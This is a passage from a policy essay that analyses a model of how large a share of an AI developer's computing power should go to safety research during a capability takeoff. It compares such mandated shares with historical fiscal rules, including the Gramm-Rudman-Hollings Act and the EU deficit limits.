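The best constant share of computing power used for safety, 14.8%, lowers the chance only from 75% to 57.7%. Reaching 51% requires a share that starts above a third and drops to 5% by the halfway point in capability. The share is highest early because knowledge gained then is useful for longer, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips.

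If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a varying share reduces it to 14%. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the takeoff. The varying share cuts H by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so the second result is hardly a separate finding.

Gan then supposes that the regulator has to choose constant shares without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. The descriptions differ, for example, in how productive the research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models. The regulator picks the shares that minimize the largest possible loss compared with an informed choice. Under the 11.5% limit, the loss is at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capability.

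In the other cases, the loss can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed computing power. Customers give up less for safety work that also improves capability, because it brings them better models sooner. An informed regulator would put the savings into more safety work. This exception is the normal case if most research improves both safety and capability.

The 0.15 points also counter only part of the case for discretion. The limit on lost services stays the same whatever the regulator learns, so the regulator can't ask customers to give up twice as much after good news about safety research. Both the informed and the uninformed choice are constant shares, so the comparison leaves out the 6.7 points lost by not varying the share. Gan also keeps the returns to extra computing power the same in all 13 cases, which excludes the possibility that researchers run out of useful experiments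 sooner than expected.

Even when committing early loses little, the result can still be dangerous. If danger continues after the takeoff, the chosen shares leave a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The probabilities mostly reflect the model's inputs. The 75% and the guess that careful regulation could reduce it to about 40% both come from the AI Futures Project's hypothetical case. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, then sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan also chose the limit on lost services and the starting shares, and assumed that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. Another of Gan's assumptions is that the value of customer services grows with the square root of their quantity. If it grew in direct proportion, the best constant shares would leave the chance of catastrophe at 64.7% instead of 57.7%.

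### Months gained at the wrong time

The AI Futures Project has a different objection to holding capability research to a constant share. This gains most of the extra time at low levels of capability, but time is worth more later, when the systems are more dangerous and can help with safety research.

Gan's formulas show how large this effect can be. A developer that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% loses roughly four months. About 3.7 of those months come before the halfway point in capability and only about 11 days come after it, although three quarters of the danger at full speed lies in the second half. Weak models do research slowly, so the first half takes about 15 of the 18 months even at full speed, and a slowdown mostly lengthens that part.

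The early months still help in the model, because safety knowledge gained then reduces the danger later. How much they would help in reality depends on whether safety research on weak models works for strong ones, and on how much AI speeds up safety research. Gan assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff but doesn't make safety research any more productive. Raising safety's share relative to the customers' share would be justified only if safety research became at least 3.2 times as productive. If AI helped safety research as much as capability research, the productivity gain would exceed that threshold, but this alone might not be enough to justify the increase.

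The disagreement matters for the 25%-by-205 proposal and the invented formula because both require more safety investment as capability rises, while Gan's best schedules reduce it once AI has taken over software engineering. A formula could raise investment until then and lower it afterwards, but its drafters would have to decide this before anyone knew how well AI could do safety research.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that early delay has some advantages. If developers can't yet protect their models from theft, spending longer at low capability leaves rivals less to steal. A safety share could also correct a weakness in the group's preferred alternative, a ceiling on risk. Assessors who judge the danger over the next few months may give a company little reason to fund research whose benefits come years later.

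### What happened to budget rules

Governments have used numerical rules for their own budgets for decades. Halac and Yared point out that such rules can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so leaving some discretion may be best.

In December 1985, the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a falling limit on the federal deficit for each year until the budget balanced in 1991. If forecasts showed a deficit too far above the limit, automatic spending cuts would follow. The law had an escape clause for wars and recessions. Congress revised the limits in 1987:

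| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 ($ billion) | Limit set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1986** | 172 | – | 221 |
| **1987** | 144 | – | 150 |
| **1988** | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| **1989** | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| **1990** | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| **1991** | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit exceeded the limit every year. Because the cuts depended on forecasts, Congress and the president could avoid them by making optimistic assumptions or moving payments from one year to another. By 1990, a weakening economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings institutions had pushed the deficit so far above the next limit that the automatic cuts would have been enormous. The threat of such severe cuts was a weak deterrent because Congress could repeal them, and it replaced the fixed targets instead.

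The new law capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required it to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Congress controlled these decisions, whereas the deficit also depended on the economy. The rules worked better for most of the 1990s, until budget surpluses appeared and Congress began to get around the rules. Limits on how a developer divides its computing power have a similar advantage over limits on total risk, which also depends on how well its safety research turns out.

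The European Union's rules limit government deficits to 3% of national income and debt to 60%, and also set requirements for spending and the cyclically adjusted budget balance. The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, the EU's independent budget watchdog, has found that governments have met the numerical rules in only just over half of cases since 1998. Enforcement has been weak. Finance ministers suspended proceedings against France and Germany in 2003, and the EU set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero in 2016. The EU activated its general escape clause when the pandemic began in March 2020 and kept it active until the end of 2023.

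A rule can have an effect even when its target is missed. The American deficit fell from about 5% of national income in 1985 to less than 3% in 1989, although economic growth accounts for part of that. Caselli and Wingender of the International Monetary Fund found in 2018 that Europe's 3% deficit limit had drawn deficits toward that level, making both large deficits and surpluses less common. A minimum safety share could likewise raise spending by the developers that spend least while giving the more careful ones an excuse to spend less.

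Gramm-Rudman-Hollings resembles a company's own safety policy, because Congress wrote the rule, had to follow it and could change it. The EU's rules are closer to a pact among rivals, who may hesitate to punish each other because they could need leniency themselves. Neither provides much evidence about a law that a government enforces on private companies.

Governments and AI developers also have different reasons for breaking their rules. A government may overspend to please today's voters and leave later ones to pay, while a developer may cut safety investment because it fears losing to a rival. Governments can usually repair their finances after a bad decade, but a developer that neglected safety while its models became dangerous might be unable to undo the harm. That favors a stricter rule for AI than for budgets. However, statisticians have measured deficits for generations, while nobody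 has much experience measuring safety investment, so the first AI rule is more likely to need revision.
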